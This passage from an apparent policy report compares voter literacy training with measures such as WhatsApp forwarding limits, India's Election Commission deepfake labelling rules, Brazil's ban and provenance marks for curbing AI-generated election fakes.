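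People with little schooling may gain less from training even when a programme reaches them. Three of the nine programmes in Democratic Erosion's brief appeared to have larger effects among people with more education or digital literacy, although only the Lahore trial compared such groups directly. The Bihar course worked in a poor rural area, but pupils had to pass a reading test to join.

The brief suggests concentrating on educated people, among other options, because current lessons work best for them. This would make the average result look better but spend public money on voters who already have more ways to check a claim. Spoken lessons might reach more of the less educated voters. Trials should then report results by age and schooling, which many don't do now. Droog and colleagues found no information on education in 45% of the experiments they reviewed.

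### Measures that do not depend on recipients' skill

Some measures change what reaches voters, even voters who would never take a course. If the share of voters exposed to the fake fell from 10% to 9%, a million fewer people would receive it. If half of them would have believed it, that would prevent 500,000 deceptions, about 17 times as many as the light programme would prevent.

In April 2020 WhatsApp began limiting messages marked "forwarded many times" to one chat at a time, and the company soon reported that people were forwarding 70% fewer of them. The limit works on encrypted messages because the app can count forwards without reading the content. But the company's figure covers both true and false messages and has no comparison group. People can also save a video and send it as new, and many copies of viral messages in Brazil had lost their forwarding mark. A forwarding limit slows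 a fake more than it stops it, which is most useful when there is still time for a correction.

Labelling and election rules affect the people who make and publish synthetic media. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) describes three advisories from India's Election Commission. In May 2024 the Commission told parties to remove offending synthetic content within three hours of being notified, but didn't define what counted as notification. In January 2025 it asked for labels, and in October 2025 it required the labels to cover at least 10% of the visible display area. Parties also had to keep records of the synthetic content they used.

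Compliance has been poor. On the eve of the final phase of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio clips implicating a member of a rival party in a scam. Fact-checkers' analyses suggest at least three of the clips were AI-generated. In January 2026, Waghre found that the posts were still online and saw no public evidence that the commission had acted. Few, if any, of the divisive AI posts from official BJP accounts in 2025 followed the labelling guidance.

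A regulator that does not enforce its rules against a party's public account is unlikely to enforce them against anonymous people in private chats. Rules can still deter campaigns that fear punishment, and removing a public post may cut off one source of forwards, but copies already in private groups would remain.

Brazil's ban on deceptive deepfakes goes further than India's advisories. Researchers counted fakes still circulating in Brazil in 2024 and 2026, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the ban.

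**Provenance marks** could help voters who know nothing about image generators, provided the app displays the marks. If 40% of fakes carried a readable mark and half of recipients noticed the warning, two million of the ten million recipients would see that AI had made the fake. If half of those two million would otherwise have believed it, and the warning changed the minds of 10% of these believers, it would protect 100,000 people. All of these shares are assumed.

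The figure for WhatsApp is now close to zero, because marks rarely reach recipients in a form they can read. The company could change this by preserving the metadata and having the recipient's phone check it. But someone determined to deceive voters could still use a tool that adds no mark, and voters used to seeing warnings might mistake an unmarked fake for a genuine recording.
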